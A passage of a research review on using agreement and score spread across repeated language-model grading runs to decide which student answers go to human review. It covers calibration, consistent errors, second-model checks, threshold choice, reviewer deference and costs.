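No single model can have come close to meeting the target, even though these figures pool all the models and datasets. A model that met it would have had a coverage of around 90%, which would have pulled its group's average above the 0.4% maximum seen here. The small nonzero averages probably reflect the order in which the calculation took tied grades.

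The same figures give a lower limit on the share of wrong grades that were unanimous. If e is the share of all grades that are wrong and d is the share on which the runs disagree, then

unanimous share of the wrong grades ≥ (e − d)/e = 1 − d/e

With 26% of grades wrong (e) and the runs disagreeing on 10.5% of grades (d), at least about 60% of the wrong grades were unanimous. This minimum is approximate because both inputs are pooled. The true share was probably higher, since the minimum applies only if every divided grade was wrong. An AUROC of 0.56 implies that the runs disagreed on roughly 19% of the wrong grades and 7% of the right ones. About four in five wrong grades would then have been unanimous, and a teacher who accepted only unanimous grades would have had an accuracy of about 77% on those grades, compared with 74% on all grades.

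All of this applies to the SD as well, because it ranks yes-or-no grades in the same order as the agreement share.

In Chen and Wan's physics study, only a third of the wrong grades were unanimous. GPT-4o graded three rubric items at once and at a slightly higher temperature, so its runs had more ways to differ. Chen and Wan also used a more lenient standard of correctness than Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, who compared each verdict with a single label from the dataset. Some of the unanimous errors Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

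### Agreement after recalibration

Cong and colleagues graded 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank with one model, gpt-oss-20b. They took the accepted grade from a single run at a temperature of 0.1. They then sampled more grades at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and measured the fraction that matched the accepted grade. This fraction differs from the agreement share because the accepted grade need not be the most common one, and the fraction can be zero if no sampled grade matches it.

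The researchers corrected each signal before measuring its calibration. They set aside 10% of the answers, about 456, and used the human marks on them for Platt scaling, a method that fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·v + b)))

Here v is the signal, expressed as confidence that the student's answer is correct, and p is the corrected probability. When the signal is agreement, v is the share of sampled grades that are "correct". The human marks determine a and b.

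The table gives the results on the other 90% of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower values are better in every column.

| Signal | Brier score | Average calibration error | Error in the worst bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
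| Combined signal without similar answers | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined signal with similar answers | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Agreement had the lowest average calibration error of the signals compared, at 2.9 percentage points, but also the largest error in a single bin, where confidence and accuracy differed by 28 points. That bin held at most about 10% of the answers, because a larger one would have pushed the average above 2.9 points. The stated probability would still have been badly misleading for students whose answers fell in that bin.

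A low calibration error does not make a signal useful for choosing which answers to review. If 70% of a model's grades are right, giving every grade a confidence of 0.7 produces a calibration error near zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates right grades from wrong ones, and both combined signals have better Brier scores than agreement.

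Token probability did worst on average calibration and on ranking. In Cong and colleagues' explanation, the model has already settled on a grade by the time it writes the label, so the probability mostly reflects how predictable the next token is. However, their formula leaves out any reasoning tokens, so the probability may be for the grade the model would give without reasoning, which could differ from the one it gave.

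### A combined signal that learns from human marks

The combined signal is based on the idea that some answers are hard for anyone to grade. Cong and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar answers from the human-marked set. They calculated the entropy of the human marks in each group. In a group of 20 answers, the entropy is 1 if 10 are marked correct and 0.29 if 19 are. They gave each new answer the entropy of the nearest group.

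A random forest, which averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees, combined this entropy with the three confidence signals and the answer's length. It learned from the human marks to predict whether a student's answer was correct, and Platt scaling then corrected its output.

The model's grades were right 70.4% of the time. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. These figures imply that only about 41% of the grades on the set-aside answers were right. On yes-or-no grades, reversing them all would have been more accurate than keeping them. The combined signal therefore held information about the right grade as well as measuring doubt, and in effect worked as an additional grader trained on human marks.

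The comparison with agreement is somewhat uneven because Platt scaling fits two numbers for agreement, while the forest can learn much more from the same 456 marked answers. The number of marked answers matters more than the percentage. A teacher who marked 10% of 100 answers would have ten examples, too few to show which kinds of answer are ambiguous. The method suits large exams, or questions that a school reuses each year.

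### Why the two studies disagree

Recalibration accounts for much of the difference. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw agreement share as the confidence, so a unanimous verdict counted as 100%. If unanimous verdicts are right 77% of the time on human-marked answers, a teacher can replace 100% with 77%, which removes most of the calibration error. This does not change the ranking of the answers, so the AUROC remains at about 0.56 and the signal is no better at finding wrong grades.

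The sampling also differed, and temperatures up to 1.0 allow more variation in the grades than 0.6 or 0.7. Cong and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b, which was also among the small models in the other study. On SciEntsBank, those small models had an average Brier score of 0.238 for agreement and 0.255 for stated confidence. The two studies therefore agree on that measure where their conditions are most alike, even without recalibration. Measuring how much each difference matters would require changing one at a time.

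Less of the second study applies to the SD. The corrected agreement signal depends on the direction of the vote, so unanimous "correct" and unanimous "incorrect" verdicts can receive different probabilities, whereas the SD is zero for both. This difference could matter, because Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that GPT-4-Turbo was usually right when it gave credit and less reliable when it refused credit. A teacher who uses the SD can account for this by checking, separately for each grade, how often it is right at a given SD.

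Neither study included multi-point grades, where the SD and the agreement share can rank answers differently. It is still unknown whether the SD would outperform stated confidence on a ten-point question.

### How a consistent error arises

A fault in the prompt or the model can bias the scores in every run alike, without adding variance. Suppose a rubric gives a point for stating that the current doubles, but a model also accepts "the current goes up". If it does so in every run, all the vague answers gain a point and none of their SDs increase.

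If a grader is consistently lenient, an answer it grades wrongly can have a smaller spread of scores than one it grades correctly. Suppose two answers both deserve 2 points and the grader tends to give one point too many. Over five runs, it gives the first answer a 3 every time and the second answer 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. The first answer gets the wrong modal score with an SD of 0, and the second gets the right one with an SD of 0.49. A teacher who reviews only the answer with the larger SD would miss the error.

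Such tendencies appeared in essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the twelve graders reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Their scores were still too high or too low, depending on the model. Subtracting each model's average severity narrowed the gap in accuracy but did not close it. A teacher can correct a constant leniency after marking a small sample by hand, but that does not correct a misreading that affects only certain answers.

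The layout of the prompt can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues cite work in which the order of the grade labels in the prompt changed the grades. If the order is the same in every run, its influence is the same too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of other models' outputs. Two had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but severe position bias, meaning that an output's place in the prompt affected the verdict.

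Gaps in the model's knowledge also cause consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Adding a reference answer to the grading prompt may therefore prevent some of these errors, which counts against Chen and Wan's choice to leave it out.

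### Consistent errors in question answering

The largest measurements of consistent errors come from factual questions rather than grading. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at 0.5. They counted a consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing. Another language model judged which answers were wrong, and the researchers disagreed with one of the 300 decisions they checked by hand.

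They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the counts for TriviaQA, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model | Consistent errors | Other errors | Consistent share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
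| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow. On TriviaQA, consistent errors increased up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and then fell somewhat, but much more slowly than other errors. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models, consistent errors fell by 21% and other errors by 54%. The larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but repeated runs can expose a smaller share of them.

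The number of consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so a grading study with only five runs probably overstates how many errors are consistent.

Some of the errors match common misconceptions. One model answered aluminium every time it was asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. The same mistake appears on many websites. Another model confused a full moon with a new moon. These are single cases, and the researchers do not claim to have established the causes.

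They also tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and both datasets. Semantic entropy is the entropy of repeated answers after grouping those with the same meaning. The self-check is the probability that the model, after reading its own answer, picks "true" over "false". A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

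| Signal | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Self-check | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples agree on every consistent error, their entropy is the lowest possible, and a correct answer can only match or exceed it. The SD would fail for the same reason. The other rows are more informative. Token probability also did poorly, but the self-check and the probe caught some of the errors that repetition missed. A similar advantage may help explain why stated confidence beat agreement in the grading study, though stated confidence is not quite the same as the self-check.

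Confident errors also persist when people change the prompt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on cases from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model was unanimously wrong for every person who ran the test in 28% of the cases, and for at least one person in 50%. Shuffling the answer options showed that part of that agreement depended on their position, and a few of the questions may have had wrong answer keys.

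Letting a model reason before it answers can make the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off and collected 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. This happened even where the answer options were fixed, as they are on a grading scale. A high token probability could also predict a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with it on. A teacher who switches reasoning on would have to recheck what each signal means.

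### Checking with a second model

A different model may not share the first model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the consistent errors of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted how often another model made the same error just as consistently. The overlap was highest on SciQ, at 28.7% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 15.9% on SciQ and 5.4% on TriviaQA.

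The researchers built a detector on this finding. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on its internal activations produces its own error score. The final score is a weighted average,

score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

where s₁ comes from the probe on the first model, s₂ from the probe on the second, and λ from tuning on separate data. For the 7-billion Qwen model's consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with the 70-billion Llama model as the checker. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues also report the checker's score by itself, which was 0.874. Most of the gain therefore came from using a larger model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored only 0.813 alone but raised the combined score to 0.845, so even a weaker model added something that the first one lacked.

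A teacher cannot easily reproduce this detector, because it needs access to both models' activations and many labelled examples. It is simpler to have two models grade the same answer and compare their scores. Korthals and colleagues obtained more informative agreement shares by pooling three models in their SURE experiment.

The low overlap may not hold for grades. Two models that both get a trivia question wrong can easily give different answers, because there are countless wrong ones, but two models that both get a yes-or-no grade wrong must agree. Disagreement therefore reveals an error only when one model grades a student's answer wrongly and the other doesn't. Suppose each of two models gets 26% of the grades wrong. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on 38% of the students' answers, and those include 74% of the first model's errors. If the second model shares half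 of the first model's errors, they disagree on 26% of the students' answers, and those include only half of the first model's errors.

Studies of multiple-choice questions suggest that it is too optimistic to assume models make errors independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so nearly every wrong majority had at least one model that disagreed with it. Flagging any disagreement could have caught those errors, but it would also have flagged every correct majority from which a single model differed.

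*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they had features in common and when both were more accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. To find out how many consistent errors a second model exposes, a teacher needs human marks on some of the answers that both models grade alike.

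## Simulated escalation to human graders

Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers and gets 150 of them wrong. A teacher escalates every answer whose repeated scores have a standard deviation (SD) above a threshold. That comes to 120 answers, of which 60 have wrong grades. The precision, or the share of escalated answers with wrong grades, is 60/120 = 0.50. The recall, or the share of wrong grades that the teacher escalates, is 60/150 = 0.40. The F1 score combines the two:

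F1 = 2·60 / (2·60 + 60 + 90) = 0.44

In the denominator, the lone 60 is the number of right grades escalated and the 90 is the number of wrong grades accepted.

If the teacher corrects all 60 errors, 90 wrong grades remain among the 880 accepted ones, an error rate of 10.2%. A teacher who picked 120 answers at random would catch about 18 errors, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 15%. Selecting answers by spread therefore catches more than three times as many errors as random selection but still misses most of them. Chen and Wan's physics results were a little worse, with a recall of 0.42 and a precision of 0.36.

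### Choosing the threshold

With a lower SD threshold, the same teacher might escalate 250 answers, 90 of them with wrong grades. The table compares the two choices.

| | 120 escalated | 250 escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades caught | 60 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Youden's index | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Wrong grades accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Error rate among accepted grades | 10.2% | 8.0% |

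A teacher with human marks from an earlier assignment can pick the threshold with the highest F1. The two thresholds here have nearly the same F1, although the second more than doubles the teacher's reading and removes a third of the remaining errors. F1 weights needless reviews and missed errors equally, but few teachers would consider them equally bad.

Youden's index is the recall plus the share of right grades accepted, minus 1. Cong and colleagues describe an earlier system, built on trained grading models, whose designers used this index to choose the threshold. Here the index is clearly higher at the lower threshold, because the 100 extra needless reviews are a small fraction of the 850 right grades. The choice of index can therefore double a teacher's workload. It may be simpler to compare the extra readings with the extra errors caught. The lower threshold adds 130 readings and catches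 30 more errors, or about one error for every four extra answers read.

An exam office may prefer to set a maximum grading error. Funayama and colleagues set one for all final grades, human and machine combined, and assumed that human graders make no mistakes. Each development set for their Japanese data had only 50 answers, so they pooled 250 marked answers to make the threshold more stable.

A small sample makes it hard to tell whether a cap on the error rate has been met. If a teacher marks 50 answers, accepts the model's grade on 40 and finds 2 of those wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. *Trust or Escalate*, which deals with models that compare pairs of outputs, seeks a provable guarantee of agreement with humans instead of relying on the observed rate. A cap can also be impossible to meet, as in the study by Vasquez Ferrer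 and colleagues, where even the unanimous grades were wrong too often to meet a 10% cap.

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, setting a target for agreement with human graders. It automatically scored 35% to 65% of the answers in three datasets at a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. The system adjusts the model's probabilities to match the model's accuracy more closely, and it learns from the teacher's corrections. It does not use repeated scores, so this coverage is little evidence of what the SD could achieve.

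The last two rules need no marked answers. One is to review a fixed share of answers, such as the 20% with the largest spread, so the teacher knows the workload in advance. However, this rule cannot rank answers with the same spread. In Chen and Wan's study, 188 of the 256 answers had five identical grades, so a teacher who wanted to review half of the answers would have had to choose 60 of the unanimous ones by some other means. The other rule is to review every answer with any disagreement, which avoids that choice, but the workload then grows with the number of runs.

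### A fixed threshold on new assignments

It is hard to tell from the data used to set a threshold whether it will still work on new questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals and colleagues took the agreement threshold of 0.7 from the first assignment and tested their SURE procedure on the other four, which had 83 questions. An answer went to simulated human review if fewer than 14 of its 20 runs agreed.

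The researchers tested three models separately and in combination. To test the combination, they pooled the models' 60 scores for each answer, drew 20 at random many times, and averaged the agreement shares across the draws.

They also converted the scores into assignment grades on the Dutch ten-point scale and checked whether each grade fell within the range that the human scores would have produced for that student. The accuracy column below is a regression estimate for an average student and question. The gap column gives the largest gap for any student, and the remaining columns give the lowest and highest values across the four assignments.

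| Grader | Scores right after review | Grades in human range before review | Grades in human range after review | Largest gap after review | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 78% | 2–15% | 20–72% | 1.6 points | 42–59% |
| gpt-5-nano | 87% | 13–48% | 50–74% | 1.9 points | 40–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 33–76% | 52–80% | 1.4 points | 78–87% |
| All three combined | 93% | 26–56% | 85–91% | 0.4 points | 26–58% |

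On the same measure, the human graders were right 91%, 93%, 94% and 95% of the time, though the 95% figure covers only the final assignment. The combination with review therefore performed like an average human grader, and the single models with review performed worse than every human grader.

Review made the most difference for students whose model scores were furthest from the human range. Before review, the combination's modal scores put one student 3.2 points below that range on the ten-point scale. After review, no student was more than 0.4 points outside it. A class average would have hidden that student, since the median gap before review was at most 0.3 points.

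The workload was much harder to predict. On the first assignment, with a tuned threshold, the combination would have saved 83% to 88% of the marking time. On the later ones, which had harder tasks such as manipulating data and drawing plots, it would have saved 26% to 58%. A teacher who planned on the earlier figure would have had several times as much marking as expected.

### Why 0.7 suited the combination

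If two of the three models give an answer 0.75 points in all 20 runs and the third always gives it 0.5, the pooled agreement share is 40/60, or 0.67. This is just below the threshold of 0.7, so the answer goes to a human. The threshold therefore works roughly as a rule that one consistently dissenting model triggers a review, and it can catch an error that one model makes in every run.

When a single model makes the same error in every run, its agreement share is 1 and no threshold can catch the error. The threshold of 0.7 also accepted wrong grades on which 14 to 19 of the 20 runs agreed. Korthals and colleagues found this threshold too lenient for single models, whose wrong grades often had high agreement. For the combination of models, 0.7 fell between a cluster of high agreement shares, where most grades were right, and a cluster of low ones, where most were wrong.

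Part of the combination's lead comes from the extra human marking. Over the four assignments, one of the graders would have saved 82% of her time with gpt-oss-20b and 46% with the combination. If a teacher using gpt-oss-20b reviewed extra answers at random until the workloads matched, accuracy would rise from 89% to about 91%. This rough estimate assumes that shares of marking time equal shares of answers and that human graders are right 93% of the time. On these assumptions, more human marking alone could account for nearly half of the four-point lead.

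The comparison with gpt-4.1-nano is fairer, because the two left humans with similar amounts of work. The combination reached 93% and gpt-4.1-nano 78%. The combination's advantage must come from better grades, a better choice of answers to review, or both.

### Other spread measures on a five-value scale

The SURE researchers also checked two other measures of spread, the average distance from the modal score and the Simpson index (the sum of the squared shares of runs that gave each score). Both added little beyond the agreement share.

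The scale makes such a result likely. Scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so many divided answers would have had runs split between two neighbouring values. If a share s of the runs gives the modal score, then

Simpson index = s² + (1 − s)²

average distance = 0.25 · (1 − s)

SD = 0.25 · √(s(1 − s))

When an answer's runs cover only two neighbouring values, each formula depends only on s, so all the measures rank these answers identically. An agreement share of 0.7 corresponds to an SD of 0.11 points, so a teacher could use either as the threshold. The measures can differ when runs cover three or more values, or two that are not neighbours, which would happen more often on a 20-point question.

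### GPT-5 and a more mixed combination

After comments from reviewers, Korthals and colleagues repeated the test on the same four assignments with larger and more varied models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's Codestral, which specialises in code. Each model scored every answer seven times, and the threshold stayed at 0.7. The table shows the share of the 46 students whose combined grade for the four assignments fell in the human range.

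| Grader | One run | Modal score | After review | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
| Codestral | 0% | 0% | 13% | about 50% |
| All three combined | – | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

Raising the share of students within the range from 87% to 96% brought in four more students and reduced the largest remaining gap from 0.5 to 0.3 points. For one grader, this would have increased review time from 52 to 432 minutes, compared with 748 minutes for marking everything by hand. Whether more than six extra hours of review is worthwhile depends on what the grades are for.

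GPT-5 gained little from human review because its repeated scores rarely differed, even on many answers it scored incorrectly. The researchers suggest that models this strong might make human review unnecessary. One course is limited evidence for that conclusion, and 13% of the course grades still fell outside a range that was often wide.

Adding two weak graders to GPT-5 helped because of the acceptance threshold, even though the combination's modal scores were far less accurate than GPT-5's before review. A grade was accepted only if at least 15 of the 21 runs agreed on it, and two models could supply only 14, so GPT-5 had to give the accepted score at least once. Since GPT-5 seldom varied, the accepted grades were mostly the ones it would have given anyway. The weaker models mainly served to flag answers for human review, but their own mistakes also triggered reviews, which added substantially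 to the human graders' work.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a panel of graders is unnecessary. It describes a system that turns exams into benchmarks with detailed rubrics. Given the rubric, cheap and expensive models graded similarly, and the choice of model accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores.

In SURE, the choice of human grader accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in question scores, yet the graders differed often enough for their accuracies to range from 91% to 95%. Two graders can be equally strict on average and still disagree about particular answers, and escalation uses those disagreements. If a clear rubric removes them as well as differences in strictness, a second model adds cost without finding errors, even where both models make the same mistake.

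### How the simulation favours human review

SURE simulated human review of escalated answers by replacing their scores with those of graders chosen at random from the group whose scores defined the correct grade. The simulated reviewers had therefore helped set the grades against which their scores were checked.

The effect can be sizeable when there are three graders, as on three of the four test assignments. Suppose each grader is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, and no two wrong scores ever match. When all three scores differ, they tie for most common, and each counts as right. Under these assumptions, each grader appears right 89% of the time. A fourth grader of equal skill, whose scores did not help define the standard, would appear right only 85% of the time.

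This advantage is probably largest on ambiguous answers, where human graders disagree and escalation is most likely. It makes review look more valuable than it would be with an outside teacher. It also makes the human graders' scores look better than the models' accepted grades, which had no part in setting the standard. The researchers report high agreement among the human graders (an intraclass correlation of 0.92 for question scores), so the true inflation may be smaller than in the example.

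Choosing graders at random also understates the effect of a single strict grader. If one strict teacher reviews every escalated answer, all the affected students lose marks, whereas drawing a different grader each time partly averages this out. The researchers recommend giving each reviewer whole questions instead of whole students, so that everyone's answer to a given question meets the same standard.

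The time savings are also simulated. Graders marked all the answers to one question before moving to the next, and a program timed each answer. A reviewer who reads 5 answers per question instead of 46 still has to learn each question's rubric, so the real saving may be smaller.

The data came from a single course with 46 students, and the training and test assignments had the same students and graders. The results combine coding exercises and written answers, so the accuracy for short answers alone is unknown. A history or biology teacher would need to test the threshold again.

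### Which students get a human review

Scores near the ends of a scale have less room to vary, so an SD threshold tends to send answers with middling scores to human graders. A student with partly correct answers gets more human attention than a strong student who wrongly loses a point in every run. If the model is too strict, as SURE's single models were even after review, the strong student's score won't be corrected unless someone appeals.

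A model also grades some students more accurately than others. In Korthals and colleagues' regression on the first assignment, the log-odds of a correct grade varied between students with a standard deviation of 0.355. For gpt-4.1-nano's modal scores, this means the chance of a correct grade is 78% for a student one standard deviation below average and 88% for a student one standard deviation above.

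Similar escalation rates would not prove that the procedure is fair. Suppose two groups of students each have 100 answers, of which 15 have wrong grades and 12 are escalated. If the escalated answers include 9 of the wrong grades in one group but only 3 in the other, the first group is left with 6 wrong grades after review and the second with 12. This could happen if a model consistently misreads a certain style of writing. A teacher can detect it only by also marking some of the accepted answers.

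Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which students their procedure escalated, but they did not test for one formally. They propose that students see the spread of the scores and grade their own answers, with the teacher stepping in where the student's grade differs from the model's. This could expose some of the model's consistent errors, because the student's judgment doesn't come from the model. The approach would probably work better for grades that are too low, since students have less reason to dispute a generous one.

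### Reviewers who see the model's grade

SURE's human graders scored the answers without seeing a model's grade. A teacher using grading software may see the model's grade, which can influence the review. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and then chose a final grade. The software labeled the 5 as a colleague's grade for some teachers and as an AI system's grade for others.

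The grade of 5 was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the work deserved a 2. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right grade without any expertise.

In the harsh version, the teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the correct grade when the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

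The experiment had no group that saw the work without a proposed grade, so it can't show how much any displayed grade distorts a review. But the teachers' grades were quite inaccurate under both labels, even though the errors in the task were easy to see. The extra deference to AI appeared when the proposed grade was too low, and SURE's models mostly erred by grading too low.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

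In the opening example, a reviewer who corrected only 40 of the 60 wrong grades would leave 110 errors instead of 90, and recall after review would fall from 0.40 to 0.27. Hiding the model's grade until the reviewer has entered a score would prevent this deference with little extra effort and match the simulation more closely.

These weaknesses matter legally in the European Union, where the AI Act classifies systems that evaluate students' performance as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Under an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027.

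### What the repeated runs cost

A teacher pays for all n runs whether or not a human later reads the answer. If c is the cost of a run, h the cost of marking one answer by hand, and e the share of marking time that remains after escalation, the procedure saves money when

n · c < (1 − e) · h

Human grading can be cheap enough that repeated model runs cost more than they save. One of SURE's graders took 748 minutes for about 3,800 answers, or about 12 seconds each, with blank answers counted as zero. At $30 an hour, that is about 10 cents per answer. If a model run costs 0.4 cents, close to what Frohn paid per judgment for GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, twenty runs cost 8 cents per answer. If those runs save 40% of the marking time, they save only 4 cents of human work. Seven runs that save 93% of the time cost about 3 cents and save about 9.

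An answer that takes two minutes to mark costs $1 to grade by hand, so even 20 runs are cheap by comparison. Small models also cost far less than 0.4 cents per run. The number of runs therefore matters most for very short answers graded by expensive models.

Setting the threshold also takes time, because a teacher has to mark the first assignment before saving any. The same grader spent 186 minutes on it. The computing time was modest. In the rerun, each model took between two and seven hours for the four assignments, and GPT-5 was the slowest.

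### Live classes and the models of 2026

SURE, Grade Guard and the physics and mathematics studies simulated escalation on answers that people had already marked. None followed a teacher who used the spread to choose which answers to read in a running course. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, worked with 19 school teachers on a grading platform, but their account does not mention escalation by spread. The teachers liked the quick written feedback but distrusted the automated scores and wanted a human to oversee them. Teachers with that attitude might review far more answers than a threshold flags, which would reduce the time saved.

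The escalation studies also did not test the strongest models of 2026. Frohn had GPT-5.4 repeat its judgments but did not simulate human review. In the nearest test of newer models, described in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Their marks fell in the same degree class as the human marks for 63% of the essays at one university, 53% at another and 35% at the third.

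All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, an essay that a human marked at 75 out of 100 received several points less from the models, and one marked at 50 received several points more. Each model gave the same or similar marks when the researchers repeated the marking at a different time. The models' marks were much closer to each other than to the human marks.

If short answers behave the same way, the SD would be small for many of the best and worst answers even though their grades were wrong. A second model would expose few of those errors because it would make similar ones. The researchers suggest comparing the AI's mark with a human's and sending large differences to another human. That would catch such errors, but a person would have to mark every essay first, so it would not save the time that escalation by spread is meant to save.
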